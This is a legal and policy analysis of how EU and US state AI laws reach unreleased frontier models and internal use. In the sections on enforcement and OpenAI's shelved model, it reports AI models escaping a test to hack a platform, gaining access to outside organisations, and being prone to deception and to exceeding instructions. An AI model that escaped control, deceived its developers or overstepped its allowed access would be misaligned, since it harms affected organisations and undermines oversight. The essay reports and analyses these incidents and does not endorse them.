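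Higher spending has the opposite effect, because it brings models far from the frontier within the rules. In December 2024 the European Commission estimated that a 10^25 FLOP training run cost tens of millions of euros, which many companies can afford. France and Germany asked for a higher threshold, but no single compute threshold can exclude the less advanced models and still cover a frontier model trained more efficiently. At 10^26, the EU rules would miss the model in the middle row of the table, which was built with a fivefold advantage in method.

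### Three hard cases

Suppose a laboratory called Cedar has raised $5 billion from investors, sells nothing and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Because investment is not revenue, Cedar is a frontier developer under SB 53 but not a large one. It must report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It does not have to send Cal OES a summary of how it uses the model internally, and if it never deploys the model, it does not have to publish a transparency report either. The state would then have no routine way of finding out how capable the model is, even if it were the best in the world.

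Being part of a bigger group could change this, because the law adds up the revenue of companies under common control. A minority investor's revenue would not normally count. If Cedar began selling in 2027 and earned $2 billion that year, it would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028. The EU has no revenue test, so Cedar's compute alone would put its model far above the systemic-risk threshold, if the Act applies to the model.

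That condition determines whether the Act covers a firm that never sells in Europe. The Act applies to a provider anywhere in the world once it places a model on the EU market. If a developer clearly excludes Europe and a customer builds the model into a European product anyway, the European Commission treats the customer as the provider. The customer would then be responsible for the model, though it may know little about how it was trained. A developer that stays out of the European market can still be covered, because the Commission counts some internal uses as placing on the market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies against assuming that a model they keep in-house is out of scope. California's definitions mention neither sales nor location, but in practice the state would struggle to get reports or collect a penalty from a foreign company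 with no business there.

The thresholds are harder to apply to distillation, in which a developer trains a large "parent" model and then uses its outputs to train a smaller one that keeps much of the ability. Suppose the parent took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and the smaller model took 6 × 10^24, including the compute needed to generate its training data. The European Commission lists the parent's training among the compute that providers may leave out, which would put the smaller model below the threshold. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) interprets the same guidelines differently and counts the original model's compute toward its smaller variants. This interpretation has some support, because the Commission regards whatever a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. The explicit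 exclusion seems the better guide to which compute counts, but the guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

California's rules would cover the developer because it trained the parent model, whichever reading of the European rules is right. A rival that distilled the parent from the outside would have a capable model, a tiny compute figure and possibly no duties anywhere. An official who learned of the model's capability and low compute figure might conclude that the rival had a brilliant secret method, when it had mostly copied someone else's work.

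### Why lawmakers still count operations

The main argument for using compute is that developers can estimate it before training, when no capability test can be run. The European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy, but values it as a single number that reflects both model size and the amount of data, and that companies can calculate fairly easily. When California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions, it must similarly consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law covers it and whether outsiders can check.

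Compute is also less open to dispute than capability, because chips, hours and utilisation leave records, while experts may disagree for months over whether a model is among the most advanced. But those records are little use to an official who doesn't know that a training run took place. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the EU's Joint Research Centre, discusses how hard it is to estimate compute for complex architectures and to verify both declared and undeclared training runs.

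CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, argues that FLOP thresholds depart from the principle that law should be neutral between technologies, and may soon track risk poorly. The Joint Research Centre has looked at other criteria, including safety benchmarks and a model's reach, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). Unreleased models have no reach, so that criterion would not help identify them. Benchmarks could identify an efficient model that falls below the compute threshold, but only after training, and only if its developer has to run the tests and tries hard enough to elicit the model's capabilities.

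A law could also base its threshold on the whole company, for instance on its total spending on AI research or all the computing it uses for experiments. That would cover Cedar even though it has no revenue. It would also count the exploratory work that the EU excludes, which often produces better methods. Legislators would then have to define AI research narrowly enough to exclude, for example, a drug company with a large computing budget, and companies would have a strong incentive to classify their AI research spending as something else.

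A simpler option under existing EU law is for the Commission to add benchmarks and other indicators by delegated act, and require notification from any company whose model reaches a certain score, whatever its compute. The Act already makes capability the criterion for systemic risk and compute only a presumption, so a frontier-level model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP belongs in the systemic-risk class on paper, but its developer has no duty to tell anyone about it. The Commission's priorities for 2026 point away from this change, since the criteria for systemic risk moved down the list in the note that LexisNexis described.

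## Unreleased models under the EU AI Act

A developer can far exceed the EU's compute threshold and still have to tell the AI Office very little about a particular model. The AI Act grew out of product-safety law, and its duties for general-purpose models fall on companies that place a model on the EU market. No court has ruled on whether a company can do that merely by using a model itself, and the few short provisions that bear on the question support different answers.

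### The provisions

The Act distinguishes a *model*, the trained network, from a *system*, which combines a model with whatever else it needs to do a job, such as an interface, tools and permissions. Article 2(1), on scope, covers companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market. For systems, it covers companies that place them on the market or *put them into service* in the EU, organisations in the EU that use them, and foreign companies whose systems produce output used in the EU. It does not mention putting a general-purpose model into service.

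Under Article 3, placing on the market means making a model or system available on the EU market for the first time. Making available means supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", for money or free, so a private trial with one European customer would probably count as placing on the market. Putting into service means supplying a system for its first use, either directly to the user or "for own use in the Union", so a company can put a system into service without having any customers. Article 3's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

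Article 2(6) also exempts systems and models that a company builds and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

Most of the dispute is about Recital 97. Recitals are numbered paragraphs in a law's preamble that help courts interpret the articles but cannot override them. Recital 97 confirms that duties for models begin when a model is placed on the market. This includes cases where a provider builds its own model into its own system and then sells that system or puts it into service. But the recital exempts a provider's own model "in any case" if the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The next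 sentence says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

### The case that internal use triggers the Act

The fullest argument for covering internal models comes from Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal memorandum for Apollo Research. It has four premises:

1. A company that gives its staff in the EU an AI system to work with puts that system into service, because the definition includes a provider's own use.
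2. Companies normally build a general-purpose model into a system before they use it internally.
3. Under Recital 97, a company that puts such a system into service has placed the model inside it on the market.
4. The exclusions remove little. Article 2(8) stops applying when internal use begins, and Article 2(6) protects only models that exist purely for scientific research.

If all four hold, the duties for general-purpose models start with internal use, which may be many months before release. Pistillo presents this as the most coherent reading of the Act but calls the question open.

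The text gives good support to the premise about staff use, but only for use "in the Union", and Pistillo concedes that nobody knows how courts will interpret those words. An American company could keep a model from its European offices, though Article 2(1) might still cover the system if researchers in California sent its results to colleagues in Dublin. But that part of the article concerns systems, and the Act's duties for systems depend mostly on what they do. The Act imposes heavy duties for a system that screens job applicants and few for one that writes training code. To get a report on the model itself, the AI Office needs to rely on Recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market when its provider puts a system built on it into service.

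Companies clearly build models into systems. A model alone can only turn input into output. To do AI research, it also needs computing power, access to code and permission to run experiments. Pistillo gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent that runs on the company's Gemini models and has made training those models more efficient.

The step from system to model is the weakest, because Recital 97 also exempts purely internal processes. Pistillo quotes this exemption only in a footnote and does not answer it. He also cites the European Commission's guidelines as listing internal processes among the examples of market placement, but leaves out the condition attached to them. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the processes must be essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or affect the rights of people in the EU. Pistillo relies on the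 rule that recitals cannot override articles when he rejects a broad research exemption in Recital 109. The same rule limits how much Recital 97 can add to Article 2(1), which does not mention putting models into service.

His argument has a better defence than the one he gives. Recital 97 exempts purely internal use, then immediately provides that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations. That order suggests that lawmakers did not want the exemption to cover the most capable models. A company could reply that the word "relevant" leaves the conditions for each obligation unchanged, including market placement. I expect a court would take the sentence seriously, but would not base an entire reporting duty on it.

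The scope of the research exemption is harder to determine. The Act does not define scientific research, but Recital 25 contrasts it with "product-oriented" research, which the Act covers once a system is in service. Pistillo borrows a boundary from the EU's chemicals regulation, which treats work as scientific if it is done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and treats scaling up a production process as product-oriented. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it, but not a model that designs better reinforcement learning for the company's next product.

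Pistillo sees problems with the analogy. Some pure science is done on an enormous scale. About 3,000 people, for example, signed the paper announcing the discovery of the Higgs boson. The preamble to the EU's data protection law also counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific, a definition that would cover much of what an AI company does. The words "sole purpose" support his case better, because a general model that staff use for both research and contract work has no single purpose. But a company could train a model only to do AI research and never sell it. Such a model might contribute the most to a hidden lead, and its status under Article 2(6) is the least certain.

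### The case that it does not

On the contrary reading, the Act's duties for models do not cover a model that its developer only uses internally. Those duties apply only once a model is "placed on the market", a phrase that does not ordinarily cover a developer's own use, and Article 2(8) exempts what comes before placement. The best support for this reading is the definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3, which excludes models used for research and development before market placement. A model that searches for better training methods inside its developer literally fits that exclusion. On this view it is not a general-purpose model under the Act, so it does not matter whether its research is scientific or product-oriented.

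This reading is weaker for models that do ordinary work. Recital 97 limits the exclusion to models whose sole purpose is research, development and prototyping, and drafting contracts or maintaining the software behind a paid service is not research or prototyping. The reading also makes the recital's exemption for internal processes largely redundant. If the Act never covered internal use, lawmakers would have had no reason to exempt only uses that are purely internal, are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and do not affect people's rights.

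Pistillo also argues that if the Act covered internal systems but not the general-purpose models inside them, a company would have duties for a weak, specialised model in a sensitive job and none for its most capable model. This would be odd in a law about risk, but not absurd, since the Act often regulates how a technology is used more strictly than how powerful it is.

The European Commission's position lies between these two and fits the Act's text better than either. It treats internal use as market placement if the use is essential to what the company provides to others, or if it affects people's rights. A model that checks customers' requests for misuse would probably qualify. A model that writes most of the training data for a commercial product might qualify, depending on whether "essential" means that the company could not have made the product without the model or only that it used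 the model along the way. A model that looks for more efficient training methods, before any product is planned, probably would not qualify. The Commission's test therefore works better for models closely tied to current products than for those building up a future advantage.

### Versions of a model already on the market

None of this matters if the unreleased model is legally part of a released one. The European Commission counts everything from one large pre-training run as the same model, so the Act already covers a far stronger version that Birch trains for its own staff from the base of a model it sells in Europe. The AI Office can therefore see a lead that comes from later training more easily than one that comes from a new pre-training run, provided Birch reports the internal version.

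The same approach explains the Commission's statement to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties on systemic risk apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This describes when a provider has duties for a model covered by the Act. Which models are covered is a separate question, and Pistillo warns against confusing the two. A company that intends to sell a model must manage its risks throughout training, but if the company never intended to sell it, the Act may not cover the model at any stage.

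The law can make a company's duties today depend on what it intends to do next year. The FAQ describes the notification duty as concerning systemic-risk models "to be placed on the EU market". Officials cannot observe that intention, and the company may be undecided or change its mind after a year of internal use.

### What signatories of the Code report, and when

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice sets out specific documents for meeting the Act's general duties. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and the list included no major Chinese developer. A company that does not sign must still meet the Act's duties and show the AI Office by other means that it does, so officials may find its documents harder to compare with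 the others.

The first document is the Framework, which describes how a company assesses and reduces systemic risk across all its models. A signatory must complete it within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model has reached the compute threshold, and at least two weeks before that model goes on the market. The AI Office receives it within five business days. Most of it concerns procedure, but the company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached, whether or not it releases that model. The estimate can be a range or a probability, so officials learn roughly when the company expects a jump in dangerous capability. Because each company defines its own tiers, they can't use the estimate to compare its models with a rival's.

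Measure 1.2 requires signatories to assess risk throughout a model's lifecycle. They run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as after a certain amount of training compute or when more staff get access, and a full assessment before placing the model on the market. Measure 4.2 allows them to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Together these measures should produce a detailed record of how a model's abilities grew during training, but the Code does not require signatories to send that record to the AI Office as it accumulates.

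The AI Office gets the results in the Model Report. Under Commitment 7 of the Code, the company must deliver this report by the time it places the model on the market, or up to 15 business days later if it is acting in good faith and sends an interim version first. Under Measure 7.1, the report must describe the model's capabilities and development, the versions the company sells or uses, and how the company has used the model so far, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Few other disclosures in the European rules bear as directly on a hidden lead as this history of use, which could reveal that a company had been using the model for months to build its successor.

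Under Measure 7.3, companies describe in general terms the techniques and assets they intend to use to develop the model further over the next six months, including other AI models. An unreleased research model could therefore appear in the report on a product it is being used to improve. Because the description is general, a company might say only that it uses "internal models", which would reveal little more than that such models exist.

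Measure 7.6 requires a company to update its report on a model when something materially undermines its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable, such as a large gain in capability from further training or new tools. The company must also update the reports on its most capable models on the market at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or the company will release a more capable one within a month. Updates matter most for unreleased versions, because the original report may describe a much weaker model than the one the company's staff now use.

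### Six months inside, or for ever

Suppose Birch has signed the Code and already sells other models in Europe. It trains a new model from scratch, starts using it internally on 1 January and releases it in Europe on 1 July. The table compares what the AI Office would receive in this case with what it would receive if Birch never released the model and using it internally did not count as placing it on the market.

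| Period | Model released on 1 July | Model never released |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of pre-training | Notification with estimated compute | Probably nothing, if Birch never planned to sell it |
| 1 January to 30 June | Birch's general Framework; no regular report on this model | Birch's general Framework |
| By 1 July | Model Report, including how Birch has used the model internally | Nothing, except perhaps a mention in the report on another model |
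| After 1 July | Updates, usually every six months while it is among Birch's most capable models on the market | Nothing regular |

In the first case, officials get a good account, but late. They would know from the notification that a large model was coming, but would not learn how capable it was until about the time customers did. If published methods halve the compute needed every eight months, they become about 1.7 times as efficient in six months, so part of the lead described in the report may already be gone. The account of internal use stays useful longer, because Birch may by then be using this model to help train the next one.

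In the second case, the AI Office could still ask Birch how it manages risk, because Birch's other models make it a provider. But officials would need some reason to ask about this model, and Birch could object that the Act does not cover it. On Pistillo's reading, the difference between the columns largely disappears if Birch built the model into a system and let European staff use it, because the Model Report would then be due on 1 January in both cases.

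### The first live test

The argument gained real examples in the summer of 2026. OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. The AI Office was then about to gain its enforcement powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said they went to providers of the most advanced models around the world (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

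On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, which the Office found insufficient before sending requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays the article's account of the legal dispute. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". A Commission official, speaking anonymously, partly agreed: "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face has customers in the EU.

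The comparison explains why a regulator would want the power, but it does less to show that the Act grants it. Placing on the market and putting into service both require someone to supply something, and OpenAI did not supply its model to Hugging Face. Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as put into service. The exception for testing in real-world conditions does not fit well either, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an escape is not an intended trial. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed how far the AI Office can use its powers on a model that its developer is still testing.

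The Commission's second theory does not depend on the escape. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The theory has some basis in the Act, which requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess risks that stem from development as well as from sale and use. OpenAI and Anthropic already provide such models, but it is unclear whether a duty attached to one model extends to research on another that the company has not released.

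The two theories have very different consequences for detecting a hidden lead. If only an escape brings a model within the Act, the AI Office will learn about models that escape and cause damage, but a company whose stronger model stays contained will have nothing to report. If inadequate risk assessment during research is enough, officials could ask about internal models before anything goes wrong.

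So far their questions have concerned safety. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. An honest answer might reveal something about unreleased models. The published questions do not cover how far ahead those models are of released ones, or of a competitor's.

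On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only sent requests and was assessing the answers. Opening proceedings would not mean that either company had broken the law. If the case ended in a fine, the company could challenge it in the EU's courts, which might then decide how far the Act applies to unreleased models. If the companies changed their practices and the Commission closed the case, that question would remain unresolved.

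## Internal-use reports under California's SB 53 and similar state laws

SB 53 explicitly names internal use, so California avoided Europe's dispute over whether it counts. A large frontier developer must report on internal use even if it never sells the model. The law therefore covers models before release, as long as the company and the model are above its thresholds. Its weakness is in what the reports have to contain.

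The law requires a public framework describing the company's safety procedures, a public transparency report for each release, and a confidential summary of the risks of internal use.

### The public framework

A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, three of which directly concern models that outsiders can't use. The company must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms"; how it protects "unreleased model weights" from theft and tampering; and how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally". A company could describe all these procedures in full without revealing whether it has an unreleased model.

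The California Legislature did not define "extensively." Kwon and Casper suggest it could refer to how long or how much a company uses the model, how closely it connects the model to other systems, or how far it relies on the results. If 20 researchers at Birch run 10,000 copies of a model day and night, the use is extensive by computing but not by headcount, and Birch can choose either measure for its framework. This choice affects only the review before wide internal use. The separate duty to send summaries to the state refers to "internal use" and omits the word "extensively."

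A company must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. Since it can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, it has some incentive to keep its promises general.

### The transparency report

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Access given mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count, so a company can let outsiders test an unreleased model for months without publishing a report.

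These rules could be hard to apply to cases like PSI's proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with a non-public Anthropic model, because proving a theorem looks more like use than evaluation. If the model was new or substantially modified, Anthropic arguably owed a public report by the time PSI got access. Anthropic could reply that the access was mainly for evaluation, or that the model differed little from one it had already released. PSI's account doesn't establish whether a report was due.

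Companies also decide what counts as a substantial modification. Their frameworks must describe how they decide, but the law sets no minimum. Birch could treat any 20% increase in training compute as substantial, or only a change that moves the model into a higher risk category. Under the risk-category rule, a model could become far better at mathematics and legally remain the same version.

Even a complete transparency report contains little about how far a company's internal models are ahead of its products. It gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and other steps they took under the framework. They don't have to give the training compute, the date training ended or the date staff began using the model. With those two dates,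 an official could at least work out the size of the lead.

### The internal-use summary

The confidential report, which the law covers in one sentence, is the most relevant to a hidden lead. A large frontier developer must send Cal OES "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that it chooses and communicates in writing.

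The words "any assessment" presuppose that the company has assessed something. The duty to assess comes from the company's own framework, so a company that commits to assess its internal models once a year may have nothing new to summarise in three quarters out of four. The law doesn't define "summary", and Cal OES has no express power to approve or reject a company's schedule. If a company chose to report annually, the Attorney General could argue in court that this was unreasonable.

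"Internal use" has no definition either. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", which suggests that development and use are different. A company might therefore argue that it need not summarise risks from a model it is still training or testing. In practice the two overlap. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development".

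Quarterly reports can also miss a short period of internal use before a model is announced. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview available internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April, 42 days later. If a company reports every 91 days, a 42-day period will include a reporting date only about 46% of the time. Otherwise, the state gets its first summary covering the model after the public has heard of it. Quarterly reports work better for a model that is used only internally for a year, since Cal OES should receive about four summaries before the model is released.

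SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body. If such a contract barred the developer from telling anyone about a model, California might never receive a report on it.

### What a summary could leave out

Suppose Birch has an internal model well ahead of every competitor's. It might send Cal OES this:

> Birch assessed catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models between 1 January and 31 March. Staff used the models for software engineering, research and evaluation. Following its published framework, Birch tested whether its most capable model could assist with biological and chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or evade oversight. The model crossed one capability threshold, for cyber offence. Birch restricted access to authorised staff, monitored the model's activity and blocked its connections to outside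 systems. Birch concluded that, with these safeguards, catastrophic risk from internal use was low.

All of this could be true of a model a year ahead of the rest of the industry, and Alder could send the same text with only the company's name changed. Cal OES would usefully learn that Birch had an internal model with significant hacking ability. But Birch set the threshold itself, and a rival's released model may have crossed a similar one months earlier.

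How much a summary reveals depends on the nature of the lead, because the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The harm must come from a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with certain weapons, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control.

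| What Birch is better at | Connection to catastrophic risk | What Cal OES would probably learn |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Direct | That the model crossed Birch's threshold, and which safeguards Birch uses |
| Automating AI research | Indirect, if the model could sabotage research or escape control | That staff use the model for research, perhaps with some detail on monitoring |
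| Proving theorems | Little or none | Probably nothing |
| Training models with a fifth of the usual compute | None by itself | Nothing |

A very thin summary carries some legal risk. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a company that mentioned crossing a threshold but left out an enormous further jump in hacking ability might mislead by omission. The Attorney General would have to learn of the omission before acting on it, and the company could defend a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances. The prohibition applies even less to the table's last two rows, since a company can leave out a model's mathematical ability or training efficiency without misleading anyone about catastrophic risk.

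Delaney and colleagues propose much fuller reports, with evidence organised by *means*, *motive* and *opportunity*, both for a model that misbehaves by itself and for an employee who misuses one. Means covers what the model can do, including its scores on tests of AI research and software engineering and how much it contributes to real research. For employees, it also covers how much more the internal model helps them than public models do. Motive covers signs of bad intent, such as how a model behaves when researchers offer it an apparent chance to cheat. Opportunity covers permissions and monitoring.

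If Birch followed this guide, Cal OES would learn a good deal about Birch's best internal model and how far it exceeded the company's public ones. Delaney and colleagues also want a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model, which would remove much of the delay. They say their recommendations go beyond the legal minimum. Even these reports would focus on risk and could omit Birch's training methods.

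### Who can read the summaries

Companies submit summaries through Cal OES's secure portal. The agency's public page linking to the portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, repeats the statute's sentence on summaries but adds no guidance on what they should contain.

Cal OES must restrict access to the summaries to staff "with a specific need to know the information". The summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist or competitor can't obtain one by filing a request. An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to publish their internal risk assessments. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the change to confidential summaries among the amendments made to address opponents' concerns. The final law's stated reason for the secrecy is the danger to public safety if the information were disclosed.

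It is less clear whether other officials can see the summaries. The law lets Cal OES and the Attorney General share critical safety incident reports and employee reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it does not list internal-use summaries. Kwon and Casper describe the power to share reports more broadly, but the statute's wording supports a narrower reading. An exemption from public-records requests doesn't by itself forbid officials to share a document, so Cal OES might still argue that someone at another agency needs to know. A federal institute testing a company's models could not count on getting that company's summaries.

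From January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised information about critical safety incidents, but the report need not cover internal use. Cal OES must also review the incident reports it receives, but the law doesn't require it to review the quarterly internal-use summaries. It could comply by storing them securely and restricting access. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the summaries could become a formality unless Cal OES analyses and shares them in ways that improve regulators' understanding.

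### New York and Illinois

New York's provisions on internal use are nearly the same as California's. Kwon and Casper, who read New York's law before its final version in March 2026, found that it required the same quarterly summaries. Delaney and colleagues, writing in April, call the two texts substantially identical.

New York's law differs from California's mostly in administration. Large developers must file a registration before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, and renew it every two years. They have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. New York's office can also pass reports to other government bodies. But the law covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, which might exclude a model that researchers in San Francisco train and use entirely outside New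 York.

As Kwon and Casper point out, registration doesn't reveal what models a company has.

Illinois's law differs from California's mainly in requiring audits, starting in 2028. California's legislators considered requiring independent audits from 2030 but dropped the requirement. An auditor could find that a company had left a model out of its assessments, but an audit of whether Birch followed its framework would not necessarily compare Birch's model with Alder's.

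By 2028, three state agencies may hold summaries from the same companies. If the companies send all three the same document, the states together will know little more than California does alone.

### What the companies' frameworks cover

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said its framework covers cyberattacks, several kinds of weapon, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and uses tiers to assess a model's capabilities. Under a separate voluntary policy, it publishes the risk reports that METR has reviewed. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic said the requirements would formalise what it and many other frontier companies already did. If so, the confidential summaries are one of the few parts of the law likely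 to give the state information that is not already online.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves both California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI applies the framework's risk assessments to the models it releases. It extends them to internal models only "in some cases", which it does not specify, and only for the risk that a model circumvents oversight. SB 53 requires companies to describe their approach to all catastrophic risk from internal use and gives circumvention only as an example, so OpenAI's stated scope looks narrower than what the law requires it to address.

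The framework defines three tiers in each of three areas: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and loss of control. A model in the top tier for loss of control is better than the most expert humans at most complex projects and can work autonomously for long periods. If OpenAI told Cal OES that an internal model had reached this tier while its products remained a tier below, the state would learn that the internal model was far more capable than the products. But a model can improve a great deal without moving up a tier, and OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

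OpenAI's framework also contains nothing about summaries to Cal OES or their schedule. OpenAI doesn't have to publish these details, but without them an outsider can't tell whether it reports quarterly or less often.

### Two complaints against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Its February 2026 complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. As Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026), OpenAI's voluntary safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, called for extra safeguards against deception, sabotage and hidden abilities in such models. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

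OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to high-risk models that could also work independently for long periods, and that this one couldn't. It said it had no definitive test for this ability and relied on proxy tests and expert judgement. It conceded that the policy's wording was ambiguous, but Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said it did not look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

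The September complaint was about the new framework. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, OpenAI had not published risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had instead assessed the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models under its Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project said has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident it complied, and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

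The complaint has a reasonable basis in the text. OpenAI says in its legal framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks, and SB 53 requires a large developer to include summaries of its assessments and their results in the transparency report. OpenAI should therefore have published a summary if it made the assessment, and may have failed to follow its framework if it made none. Its best defence is probably its promise to use risk tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". The complaint is weaker on harmful manipulation, another of the framework's categories, because OpenAI says it is still developing an approach to that risk.

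Both disputes began when outsiders compared a company's published promises with what it published at release. Nobody outside the state government can make that comparison for an internal-use summary. If a company omitted its best internal model from the summary, the Midas Project would have no document to check.

### A model that OpenAI decided not to release

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release the model (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions when pursuing a task (Jackson, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, 2026).

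The model likely exceeded 10^26 FLOP, because California counts the original training run as well as later modifications. Even if it did, OpenAI owed no transparency report because it never deployed the model. A company that finds a model too risky to release therefore does not have to publish this report, which is California's main public document on a model's risks.

If OpenAI staff used GPT-6.1 Astra for their own work, the company would have had to include any assessment of the resulting catastrophic risk in its next summary to Cal OES. If they only tested it, OpenAI might argue that this was development rather than internal use. The law separately requires developers to report a model that deceives them, but exempts deception during a test designed to provoke it. What the public knows about GPT-6.1 Astra therefore comes from OpenAI and the press. The same was true a month earlier, when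 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company had paused some internal work on that model until it had better security.

SB 53 may have influenced OpenAI's decision to stop the release. OpenAI's framework commits it not to deploy a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable, and the law makes that commitment enforceable. But OpenAI sets the standard for what is acceptable and judges whether a model meets it. Jackson credits the company for stopping the release but objects that a private company should not be making such decisions alone.

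None of this shows whether OpenAI had a lead. A model that fails a safety test may be more capable than anything on sale or only slightly better than its predecessor. OpenAI also said it would use the same base model for future versions of GPT-6, so cancelling the release did not remove any advantage the base model provided. California's law doesn't require OpenAI to discuss the abandoned version when it releases a successor. But if GPT-6.1 Astra came from the same large pre-training run as a model OpenAI already sold in Europe, the European Commission would treat it as a version of that model, and OpenAI might have to cover it in an updated Model Report.

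### Was it a mistake to leave so much open?

A law this loose makes sense because tests and safeguards change quickly. A legislature that specified them in 2025 would probably have required some that were useless by the end of 2026. Companies can adapt their frameworks without waiting for legislators to change the law. The burden is also small, since a company that already assesses its internal models only has to summarise the results.

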